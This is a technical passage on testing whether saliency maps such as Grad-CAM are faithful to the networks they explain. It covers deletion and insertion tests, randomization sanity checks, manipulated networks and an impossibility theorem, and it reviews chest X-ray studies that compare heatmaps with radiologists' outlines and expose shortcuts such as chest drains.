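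The gap between Grad-CAM and CAM is also hard to interpret. On any network where CAM can run, the two methods give the same map before the ReLU, so the gap probably comes from the ReLU or from comparing different networks.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test uses the map to decide what to cover. The program divides the image into patches and ranks them by brightness in the map. It covers the brightest patches, runs the network, covers the next brightest, and continues until the whole image is covered. If the map is faithful, the label's probability should fall quickly, so the area under the curve of probabilities should be small.

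An insertion test begins with an empty image and restores the patches in the same order. The probability should rise quickly, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. Gupta and colleagues' score for completeness and soundness is a version of this test that averages the probability over every number of retained pixels.

The next table shows the results of both tests for the "dog" label, along with a control in which the patches are ranked by the cat map. The rankings use the values before the ReLU to avoid ties.

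| Test and map used | Start | 1 cell | 2 cells | 3 cells | 4 cells | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deletion, dog map | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| deletion, cat map | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| insertion, dog map | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| insertion, cat map | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The areas mean little without a control. The network has no bias terms, so even the empty image has a "dog" probability of 0.50, and no map could bring the deletion area close to zero. The difference between 0.45 and 0.75 is informative because both numbers come from the same network, image and label.

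Average drop, introduced earlier, uses a single comparison instead of a curve. It measures the share of its score that a label loses when the program multiplies the image by the map. For the dog map, the masked image has a logit of 1.3 and a probability of 0.79. This is higher than the original 0.73, so the drop is zero.

*BarkNet-Lite* (Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) trained a convolutional network to recognize 20 tree species from photographs of bark. It tested the network's maps on 200 images and included a random control for deletion and insertion.

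| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Average drop, percent (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| random control | 0.342 | 0.354 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.306 | 0.454 | 35.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.298 | 0.476 | 6.64 |

Grad-CAM's deletion area was 13 percent smaller than the control's, and its insertion area was 34 percent larger. Ali and colleagues call the separation modest and attribute this to bark texture, which extends over the whole trunk, so covering one part leaves plenty of it elsewhere. The deletion areas varied widely, with a reported spread of 0.154 around the mean, more than three times the gap to the control. The test is therefore much stronger evidence about the average map than about any single map.

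A random control is also easy to beat. People usually put the trunk near the middle of the photograph, so a fixed map with a bright spot in the center might do better than random patches too. Adding that map as a second control would show how much of the gain comes from the network rather than from how people take pictures.

Grad-CAM had a much lower average drop than Grad-CAM++ here, but David and colleagues found that Grad-CAM++ had a lower average drop than CAM in their multilabel masking benchmark. Evidently, a ranking by average drop on one dataset may not hold on another.

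### Pictures unlike the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that a photograph with gray holes doesn't look like anything in the training set. The score may fall because the evidence is gone or because the network is reacting to the holes. Another problem is that there are many ways to alter a region, and each gives different measurements (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*).

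One reply is to retrain the network. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the remove-and-retrain test, which Hooker and colleagues proposed. The test removes the pixels that are brightest in each map from the training images, then trains a new classifier on what remains. Holes are no longer unfamiliar input, because the new classifier was trained on images that contain them. If accuracy still falls steeply as the test removes more pixels, the maps had marked information that the task needs.

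Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) report in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that several attribution methods did hardly better than random rankings in Hooker and colleagues' benchmark. But the benchmark tests a retrained classifier, which can learn from evidence that the original ignored. Suppose the original network recognized trains only by their carriages, and the maps correctly marked the carriages. With the carriages removed, a retrained network could learn to use the rails and remain accurate, and the maps would fail the test despite being correct.

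Another approach is to fill the removed regions with something more natural. Binder and colleagues replaced patches with the same patches from a blurred copy of the image, which removes texture but keeps the colors. More elaborate methods try to keep the altered image close to the training distribution. These methods reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because a blurred train is still unusual and a realistic fill can introduce new evidence.

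### A comparison on breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the choice of filling matters. They trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches instead of sliding filters over it, to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They then ran deletion tests on class-specific methods, which produce a separate map for each class, using four ways of removing a patch.

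Three of the fillings replaced the patch with a fixed value: black, white, or the lowest intensity in the image. The black and white values lay outside the range of the test scans. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the transformer's calculations. The table gives the deletion areas for the random control and three of the methods, including Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines the transformer's attention weights across layers with gradients.

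| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random control | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the class-specific methods all scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and the random control scored 0.355. A researcher using only black patches would have concluded that none of the maps was much better than chance. But with attention masking, Grad-CAM did far better than the control on the same scans and network. Poolpol and colleagues suspect that black patches were so unlike the network's usual input that their position hardly mattered.

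They also emphasize that the ranking of methods changed with the filling. The evidence for this is weak for the two best methods, because their confidence intervals overlap in every column. It is much clearer that the differences between methods shrank sharply under black masking, which is the more useful warning for anyone reading a deletion score.

Poolpol and colleagues also averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients in place of the ReLU, to get a single map not specific to any class. Under attention masking, this raised the deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the control's 0.512. Much of Grad-CAM's success in this test therefore came from explaining the right class.

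A viewer could not have predicted the scores by looking at the maps. All the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in a malignant case, but their deletion scores differed considerably. For a scan without a lesion, the two best methods produced noticeably different maps.

These results come from a single network with an accuracy of 0.57 on 116 test scans, so the ranking may not hold for convolutional classifiers. Attention masking, the preferred remedy, has no counterpart in an ordinary convolutional network because the filters need a value at every pixel. For such a network, it is safer to repeat the test with several fillings and a random control for each.

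### Several labels under one mask

In a multilabel image, a patch that hides the evidence for one label can also change the scores of other labels. The next table gives the logits in the dog, cat and horse example after covering one cell, under the same assumption as before.

| Cell covered | Dog | Cat | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| top left (dog on sofa) | −0.25 | 1.25 | −0.95 |
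| top right (sofa) | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.85 |
| bottom right (cat) | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Covering the dog raises the cat logit, because the dog channel has a negative weight for "cat". Covering the cat makes the classifier predict "horse". A deletion test that records only the score of the label whose map it uses would miss these effects, even though each run of the network outputs a score for every label. If hiding one object regularly lowers another label's score, that pair of labels is a candidate for an editing test like the one described for trains and rails.

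The results are easier to interpret with sigmoid outputs than with softmax, because a label's sigmoid probability depends only on its own logit. In a softmax classifier, covering the cat could raise the "dog" probability just by lowering the cat logit.

Deletion curves based on sigmoid probabilities can mislead when those probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If covering a region lowers a logit from 10 to 6, the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.998, and the curve looks flat. If a label's probability starts at 0.02, it can fall by at most 0.02, so any map for that label gets a very small deletion area. Recording logits avoids the flat curves, and testing only labels above the threshold avoids the misleadingly small areas.

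Another label's map for the same picture is a useful extra control, as in the deletion table for the dog. Comparison with a random control only shows whether a map marks something important. If deleting the regions marked by the cat map lowers the "dog" score as much as deleting those marked by the dog map, the maps may mark the animals without separating the evidence for each label.

Retraining is less suitable when images have several labels. Each label has its own map, so each would need its own training set and a new network trained on it. Retraining also reinforces the dependence on context that multilabel training already encourages. If the skis are removed from a photograph but the label "ski" is kept, the new network learns to predict skis from the skier.

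### Randomizing the weights or the labels

Some tests change the network and keep the image fixed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) began from the observation that an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. An edge detector has no access to the classifier, so its pictures cannot explain the classifier's output, however convincing they look.

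Their weight randomization test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. The program computes a map with the trained network, then randomizes the output layer's weights and computes the map again. It continues layer by layer toward the input until the whole network is random, and compares each map with the original. In another version, it randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact. If the map hardly changes, the method depends little on what the network learned.

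In the label randomization test, researchers shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network on them. Adebayo and colleagues' network memorized the shuffled labels, with more than 95 percent accuracy on the training set. On test images, such a network can do no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method that gives similar maps for both networks cannot be explaining how images relate to labels.

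Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test in 17 steps on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They also ran it on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, Grad-CAM's maps changed and became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls these two methods essentially edge detectors.

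Guided Grad-CAM failed even though it had the highest correlation with occlusion in the 2017 comparison. The two results are compatible because the Grad-CAM heatmap in the product can show where the evidence is, while the fine lines come mostly from the image. Readers who take those lines as details the network used are likely to be misled.

One plot also makes Grad-CAM's pass less clear-cut. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of the maps from Inception v3 with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, contrast and patterns of small patches. Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. The researchers still counted Grad-CAM as a pass because its heatmaps visibly changed.

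In a network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM will almost certainly pass the first step of the weight test, which randomizes the output layer, because its channel weights are that layer's weights. If the dog's weights become −0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, the dog map before the ReLU changes from 5, 1, 0, −2 to −1, 0.2, 0, 3.2, and its peak moves to the cat.

A faithful method must pass, but passing does not prove that a method is faithful, because a map can change with the network and still be wrong for every version of it. Cai's control method, which gives each channel a random weight, would produce a different map every time and so would appear to pass, although it was by far the worst method in the masking tests. Grad-CAM is sensitive to the network's weights, yet on the modified VGG-16 it highlighted a strip that the network could not use.

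The tests need some changes when images have several labels. Shuffling whole label lists between images preserves which labels appear together, so a network can still learn that skis tend to appear with people. Shuffling each label separately also removes this pattern.

A multilabel network also allows a more specific weight test, which randomizes only one label's weights in the output layer. That label's map should change, and all the other maps should stay exactly the same. If randomizing the dog weights changes the cat map, the code is probably mixing gradients from different labels.

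### Objections to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some methods may fail the weight test because of the test images. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. An untrained network responds to the digit because it is there, and a trained network responds because it determines the label, so a good method should highlight it for both. Similar maps would then result from the task, not from a fault in the method. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centered object, may have the same effect.

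In causal terms, the task influences both the network that training produces and the images on which researchers compare the maps. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose to measure the effect of training on the map $S$ over a range of tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(t \mid x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is the random one. If a method's maps for $M_t$ and $M'$ differ on some suitable tasks, the method is sensitive to the network after all.

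To create such tasks, they joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one picture in each pair determining the label. The trained network's maps highlighted that picture, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both. This was true for plain gradients and for Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test.

Yona and Greenfeld did not test Grad-CAM, and they base the comparison on example maps. But their argument suggests that photographs of several objects are better for testing than photographs of one, because a map has to highlight one object and not the others. Multilabel datasets already contain such photographs. However, Yona and Greenfeld warn that nearly every method may pass the revised test, in which case it would not help anyone choose between methods.

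Binder and colleagues object to using the degree of change as a score. For each patch, the SSIM between two maps is a product of two factors. One compares the averages of the two patches, and the other compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the patches at the same position in the two maps, cov is their covariance, var is the variance within a patch, and $c$ is a constant. If the two maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and this factor is close to zero, so the method appears extremely sensitive to the network even though its maps contain no information. This effect favors noisy gradient maps over smooth methods such as Grad-CAM, which may partly explain Grad-CAM's high SSIM on Inception v3.

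Another problem is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Channels with large activations will probably still dominate the output when the layers above them have random weights. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for a single neuron with two equally numerous groups of inputs, where the inputs in the first group are at least ten times as large as those in the second. When the first group's contribution is positive, under their formula the second group has at most about a 3 percent chance of contributing more.

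The dog and cat example is a simple case of the same effect. The bottom left cell has no activation, so it stays at zero in the map whatever weights the output layer has, and a faithful method should keep it dark before and after randomization. Networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, preserve even more because part of the signal bypasses the randomized layer. In a ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomizing some of the layers were clearly correlated, so the maps should have stayed partly similar too.

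Binder and colleagues also compared pixel-level methods on both kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients when they randomized the network, but substantially better when they replaced image patches with blurred ones. They conclude that weight randomization should be used only to check whether the network affects the map, not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. One version averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that a method gains less from noise. This slightly reduced the largest SSIM difference between methods, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

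The other version does not compare maps directly. It measures how much more complex the map becomes after the program has randomized the whole network:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map from the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a map's values, which is high when they are spread evenly over many levels. No method was best on all the datasets and networks, and no method's maps became as disordered as a random map.

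This measure avoids the problem with noise, but it assumes that a random network should produce a more complex map. With Grad-CAM, every cell can be negative after randomization. The ReLU then leaves a blank map with zero entropy, and the method gets the worst possible score even though its map changed completely. Computing the entropy before the ReLU would avoid this.

Recent applied studies combine both kinds of test. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) uses deletion and insertion to check whether the network relied on the highlighted region, and weight randomization to check that the map shows more than the image's edges. Ali and colleagues ran both kinds of test on bark images. Their maps became almost uniform when they randomized the output layer and the last stage of the network, which rules out that the maps only detect edges. Their modest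 deletion result is still the better guide to how faithful the maps are.

### Networks altered to mislead

The weight test checks that a map changes when the network changes a great deal. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that maps can also change a great deal when the network's predictions barely change. They trained ImageNet classifiers further, with an added objective designed to change the maps. The altered networks classified images almost as accurately as before, but their maps, including those from Grad-CAM, highlighted different regions.

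For a network with global average pooling, the proof that the map divides up the logit holds for any weights, so the altered map still shows correctly how much each grid cell contributed. But each cell can draw on most of the image, so training can move a contribution to a different cell while the evidence stays in the same place in the image. The map is then misleading about which pixels contain that evidence.

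A plausible map from a network that someone else trained is therefore weak evidence that the network uses appropriate features, especially if the supplier benefits from making the network look good. Good accuracy doesn't rule out manipulation either. Covering or replacing parts of the image is a better check, because it measures the effect on the scores directly and doesn't rely on the map.

Imperceptible changes to the image can also alter saliency maps, according to work cited by Poolpol and colleagues. Both results come from deliberate manipulation, so they show that misleading maps are possible but not how often ordinary training produces them.

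### An impossibility theorem

Testing cannot show that a method works for every network, so some researchers look for general proofs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that, with a broad group of methods, users trying to infer how a model would respond to a change in a feature may do no better than random guessing.

The theorem has three main premises. The method must be complete, meaning that its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. (Gupta and colleagues use the word differently.) The method must also be linear, meaning that the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. Finally, the models must come from a sufficiently flexible class, such as neural networks. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are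 both complete and linear.

Two models with a single feature illustrate the source of the difficulty. In both, the feature $A$ has the value 2 and the baseline is 0. The first model computes $z = A/2$, so its output rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second model's output rises to 2 at $A = 1$, then falls to 1 at $A = 2$.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Output at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
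| steady rise | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| rise, then fall | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A complete method must assign the feature a value of 1 in both models, because the two models give the same output as each other at 0 and at 2. But a small increase in the feature raises one model's output and lowers the other's, so a user cannot tell from the attribution which model they have. If the method is also linear, the same argument applies to models that add up the effects of many features.

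Whether Grad-CAM meets the theorem's premises depends on what counts as a feature. If the features are the cells of the final grid in a network with global average pooling, the map before the ReLU is complete, with an all-zero grid as the baseline. It is also linear, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. But the logit is a fixed weighted sum of the grid's values, so these models are not flexible enough for the theorem, and their output cannot rise and then fall as in the example. The signed map correctly predicts how dimming or removing a cell would change the logit.

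The theorem doesn't cover standard Grad-CAM maps. If the features are pixels, the network is flexible enough for the theorem, but the map isn't complete. The bias need not equal the logit of any baseline image, and the ReLU removes the negative values. In VGG-16, the cells need not add up to the logit even before the ReLU.

These methods may still fail where complete methods do, because the theorem only gives conditions under which a method must fail. A method that doesn't meet them can fail for other reasons, as Grad-CAM did when its map was blank for the saturated feature discussed earlier.

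Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then running it repeatedly on inputs that test it. To find out whether rails raise the "train" score, for example, one would change the rails and see how the score changes. One would use the map only to pick out the rails as worth testing.

### What each test can establish

| Test | What failing it shows | What passing it leaves open |
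|---|---|---|
| comparison with occlusion | the map and the covered patches rank regions differently, and either could be at fault | whether regions matter in combination, as when either of two wheels is enough |
| deletion and insertion, with a random control | under that kind of filling, the highlighted regions affect the score no more than random ones | whether the score reacted to missing evidence or to the filling, and whether another label's map would do as well |
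| average drop | the highlighted region does not sustain the score by itself | whether the map passed only because it covers much of the image |
| remove and retrain | a new network can learn the label from what remains | what the original network used |
| weight randomization | the map depends little on what the network learned | whether the map is right about the trained network |
| label randomization | the map depends little on how images relate to labels | whether the map marks the evidence for a particular label |
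| randomizing one label's weights | the code ignores the chosen label or mixes several labels | whether the separate maps are faithful |

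## Evidence from chest X-rays

Chest X-ray classifiers are among the best-studied multilabel networks. One network scores a list of findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, and Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for each. Radiologists can outline many of these findings, so researchers can compare the heatmaps with expert outlines. Most of the evidence is about localization, with much less about faithfulness or whether heatmaps help doctors.

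### The usual classifier

Large public datasets made these classifiers possible, according to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*. The labels in ChestX-ray8 came from automatic text mining. CheXNet, a 121-layer DenseNet, learned to detect pneumonia and then all 14 findings in ChestX-ray14. In the retrospective study *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, a related system, CheXNeXt, performed comparably to practicing radiologists on several findings.

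CheXpert, now one of the standard benchmarks, also records when a finding is uncertain. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) used CheXpert's training set of 223,414 X-rays from 64,540 patients, with a yes-or-no label for each of 14 classes. The classes include pneumonia, pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

Alam, Baldvinsson and Wang used a typical setup in *Exploring LRP and Grad-CAM visualization to interpret multi-label-multi-class pathology prediction*. They trained a DenseNet-121, pretrained on ImageNet, on CheXpert for up to 100 epochs. Each label in this kind of multilabel network has its own sigmoid node.

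Alam and colleagues counted uncertain labels as negative, which can affect the maps. If an X-ray with possible pneumonia is labeled negative, training lowers the "pneumonia" score for an image that may well show the disease, and tends to lower the weights of the channels that respond to the suspicious area.

DenseNet-121 ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so for each of the 14 labels, a Grad-CAM map taken just before pooling, without Grad-CAM's final ReLU, gives each grid cell's exact contribution to the label's logit. It does not give the exact contribution of each pixel.

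As with DenseNet-201, a map computed from the last convolution would account for only a small part of the logit, because that layer outputs 32 of the 1,024 channels that the network pools.

Some CheXpert labels overlap in meaning. Pneumonia usually appears as an opacity, a pale area in the lung, so the maps for "pneumonia" and "lung opacity" should often highlight the same place. Similar maps for these two labels do not show that Grad-CAM lacks class sensitivity.

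The label "no finding" is harder to explain with a heatmap. An abnormality would be evidence against the label, but the ReLU removes the negative cells that would show it. The standard map can therefore highlight only regions that the network treats as normal. A user would need the signed map, without the ReLU, to see why a network did not predict "no finding". Alam and colleagues include Grad-CAM maps for both correct and incorrect "no finding" predictions.

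### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and colleagues published a widely cited comparison of saliency methods in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, the team wanted to measure how reliable and accurate seven widely used methods were. They tested the methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, on several network architectures.

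Radiologists outlined ten common findings on chest X-rays to provide the reference. Other radiologists marked the same X-rays, and their agreement with the reference served as a human benchmark. This is a fairer standard than perfect overlap because experts also disagree about where a hazy finding ends.

Saporta and colleagues measured IoU and the hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's highest point falls inside the outline. A map can have a good hit rate and a poor IoU if its peak is in the right place but its bright area is much too large.

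Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven methods, including Grad-CAM, did worse than the radiologists. This is good evidence that a Grad-CAM map is not a substitute for an expert's outline. Grad-CAM generally did better than the other six methods, according to the summary in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma images.

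The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small findings and for findings with complex shapes. The coarse grid could cause part of this gap even if the channel weights had no error. If a finding fills a quarter of one grid cell, a map that highlights exactly that cell has an IoU of only 0.25 when enlarged without smoothing.

A pneumothorax often appears as a thin strip along the edge of the lung. If the strip crosses six cells of the Grad-CAM map and fills a fifth of each, highlighting those six cells gives an IoU of 0.2, and no other choice of cells gives a higher one. Smoothing changes the IoU somewhat but adds no information about where in a cell the finding lies. Radiologists outline findings on the full-resolution image, so they don't have this limit.

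Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM maps matched the outlines better when the network was more confident. One possible reason is that large, obvious findings are easier both to classify and to locate. A high probability doesn't guarantee a reliable map, however, because something outside the finding can also make the network confident.

Comparing the maps with outlines tests the classifier and the saliency method together, so a low IoU doesn't show which of them is responsible. The study therefore establishes little about whether the maps are faithful to the classifier. Its results still matter in a clinic, where a doctor may assume that the bright area is where the disease is. Ridley quotes the team's conclusion that saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

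### Four criteria for a medical heatmap

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tests how well saliency maps localize abnormalities, whether they depend on the network's weights, and whether separately trained networks produce similar maps. It compares eight methods, including plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and XRAI, which divides the image into regions and adds up the evidence in each.

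The study used two datasets with one label each, so it tests single maps, not the differences between maps for different labels. The first dataset contained 10,675 X-rays, some with a pneumothorax outlined, and the second contained 14,863, some with pneumonia marked by boxes. Arun and colleagues trained InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 classifiers on each. The classifiers were fairly accurate, with areas under the ROC curve (AUROC) between 0.889 and 0.936. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one.

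For localization, they compared the maps with two alternatives. One was a network trained directly on the outlines or boxes, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia. The other was a single map used for every patient, regardless of the image, made by averaging all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation sets.

The fixed map is a hard control to beat, because people stand in much the same position for a chest X-ray and many findings occur in typical places. The next table gives the AUROC for locating the finding, with each pixel counted as one case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

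| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.651 | 0.809 |
| fixed average map | 0.730 | 0.886 |
| XRAI | 0.800 | 0.890 |
| network trained to localize | 0.874 | 0.947 |

Grad-CAM had a lower AUROC than the fixed map on both datasets. Arun and colleagues preferred the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a map highlights the finding and little else, because the many pixels outside a finding can inflate AUROC. By this measure, Grad-CAM was not significantly different from the fixed map for pneumothorax and was below it for pneumonia. XRAI, the best of the eight methods, scored 0.224 for pneumothorax, compared with 0.404 for the U-Net, and 0.519 for pneumonia, compared with 0.596 for the RetinaNet.

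The comparison with trained localizers is less informative about saliency maps as explanations. The U-Net learned from outlines that the classifiers never saw, and its output doesn't show which parts of an image a classifier used. But the result supports Arun and colleagues' recommendation to train a detection or segmentation model if the goal is to locate the abnormality.

The test of sensitivity to the weights randomized InceptionV3 layer by layer and used SSIM to compare the new maps with the originals. A method passed if its map from the randomized network was less similar to the original than maps of two different patients typically are to each other.

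Repeatability is the similarity between maps from two separately trained InceptionV3 networks, and reproducibility is the similarity between maps from an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet-121. Higher is better for both. The following table shows Grad-CAM's results on all four criteria.

| Criterion | Standard | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| localization | fixed average map | no significant difference | worse |
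| localization | network trained to localize | worse | worse |
| sensitivity to weights | similarity of maps of different patients | pass (0.430 against 0.435) | pass (0.369 against 0.542) |
| repeatability | SSIM of 0.5 | below | above |
| repeatability | two networks trained to localize | below | below |
| reproducibility | SSIM of 0.5 | below | above |
| reproducibility | two networks trained to localize | below | below |

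Grad-CAM passed the weight test on both datasets, but much more clearly for pneumonia than for pneumothorax, where the margin was only 0.005 and the reported spread was 0.106. Guided Backpropagation also passed on both datasets, although it had failed the original randomization tests. It passed only when the randomization reached the lowest layer, so this result is weak evidence that its maps explain the classifier.

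Grad-CAM did better in a comparison of trained and random networks. For both findings, its maps located the abnormality significantly better when the network was trained, so they do reflect something the network learned about the finding. SmoothGrad located pneumonia better when the network was random.

Poor repeatability between networks is not necessarily a fault in the saliency method, because two networks can reach similar accuracy using different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ. Arun and colleagues accept that interpretations can differ between models but consider some stability desirable. They also note that changing one cell of the 10 × 10 grid can alter a large part of the enlarged map.

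The standards for repeatability are also debatable. The value of 0.5 is only the midpoint of the scale. The two U-Nets' SSIM of 0.976 may be so high partly because their outputs are nearly black wherever there is no pneumothorax, and SSIM scores two black areas as identical.

XRAI's results show why these criteria should be judged separately. It located findings best and was the most repeatable method, but it failed the test of sensitivity to the network's weights on both datasets. A method that draws regions along edges in the image can produce stable, well-placed maps that depend too little on the network. Of the four criteria, only sensitivity to weights is directly relevant to faithfulness. A faithful method must pass this test, but passing doesn't prove that a method is faithful.

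### Drains, markers and portable machines

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air escape. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to use it as evidence for the pneumothorax label. This is dangerous because the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a drain yet.

Arun and colleagues note that much of the drain may lie outside the outlined finding. A map that correctly highlights a drain would then score lower on localization, as would a map that highlights the rails for the label "train".

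CheXpert has a separate label for support devices, so the map for that label can be compared with the map for "pneumothorax". If both maps peak on the drain, the classifier may be using the drain for both labels. But a contrastive map could hide this problem. Suppose one channel responds to the drain and another to the edge of the collapsed lung, each has an average of 1, and the weights are as follows.

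| Channel | "Pneumothorax" weight | "Support devices" weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| drain | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| lung edge | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The pneumothorax logit is 3, and two thirds of it comes from the drain, as the ordinary Grad-CAM map shows. MinMax-CAM, which subtracts the weights of the other labels present, gives the drain a negative weight and highlights only the lung edge. A radiologist would probably find the MinMax-CAM map more convincing, although the drain is the main reason for the score. Removing the drain from the image would lower the logit to 1 and the probability from 0.95 to 0.73.

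Researchers can also find this shortcut without heatmaps. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (cited by Arun and colleagues) recorded which X-rays contained drains and compared the classifier's results with and without them. The classifier did considerably worse on pneumothorax without a drain. This comparison measures the failure directly, but someone must first suspect that the classifier relies on drains.

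Heatmaps were more useful in the case of laterality markers, the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show the left or right side. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network to identify an X-ray's hospital system. On average, the network's heatmaps were especially strong in the corners, and heatmaps of individual X-rays highlighted the token.

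If one hospital has more pneumonia patients than another, a classifier can use its markers as indirect evidence for pneumonia. The heatmaps showed that a network can recognize a hospital by its markers, but not that a particular pneumonia classifier does so. Saliency maps are still well suited to this case because the marker is visible, usually near the edge of the image, and plainly unrelated to the lungs.

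Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. Arun and colleagues mention that the use of a portable X-ray machine may be a sign that a patient is in the hospital, which could be associated with pneumonia. The machine affects the appearance of the whole image, so the evidence may be spread over every cell.

Display settings can hide most of the evidence when it is spread across the image. Suppose four cells contribute 1, 1, 1 and 1.2 to the "pneumonia" logit. Min-max scaling turns these values into 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the reader sees one bright spot even though the evidence was almost evenly spread. Dividing by the maximum gives 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 and 1, which preserves the spread. But even this map doesn't show that the X-ray machine caused the pattern.

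### Newer comparisons

*MedicalPatchNet* evaluates saliency maps on CheXlocalize, a set of chest X-rays with outlined findings, again using hit rate and mean IoU. It compares the maps that Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM produce for an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 with those from a network that scores each patch of the X-ray separately and combines the results.

In a patch network of this kind, each patch's contribution depends only on the pixels inside it, so it is clear which pixels produced a grid cell's value. However, the network cannot relate distant parts of the image before it scores them. That may matter for an enlarged heart, which doctors judge by comparing the heart's width with the chest's.

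The benchmark is more useful for deciding which complete system locates findings most accurately than for testing whether Grad-CAM misrepresents the EfficientNet. The patch network could score better on localization even if both sets of maps are faithful to their classifiers, because the two classifiers may use different evidence.

Localization can be much worse in three-dimensional scans. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025) had a radiologist judge 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet, 50 from each of three datasets, without knowing which method had produced them. The radiologist found that 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion and that none pointed accurately to its core. These are one reader's judgments on a different type of image, so they are weak evidence about chest X-rays, but they do show that a heatmap's performance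 on flat images may not carry over to 3D scans.

### What clinicians do with heatmaps

A heatmap that overlaps poorly with a finding could still help a doctor, for example by making a bad prediction easier to recognize. Testing this requires an experiment in which doctors diagnose cases with and without heatmaps, including cases the classifier gets wrong.

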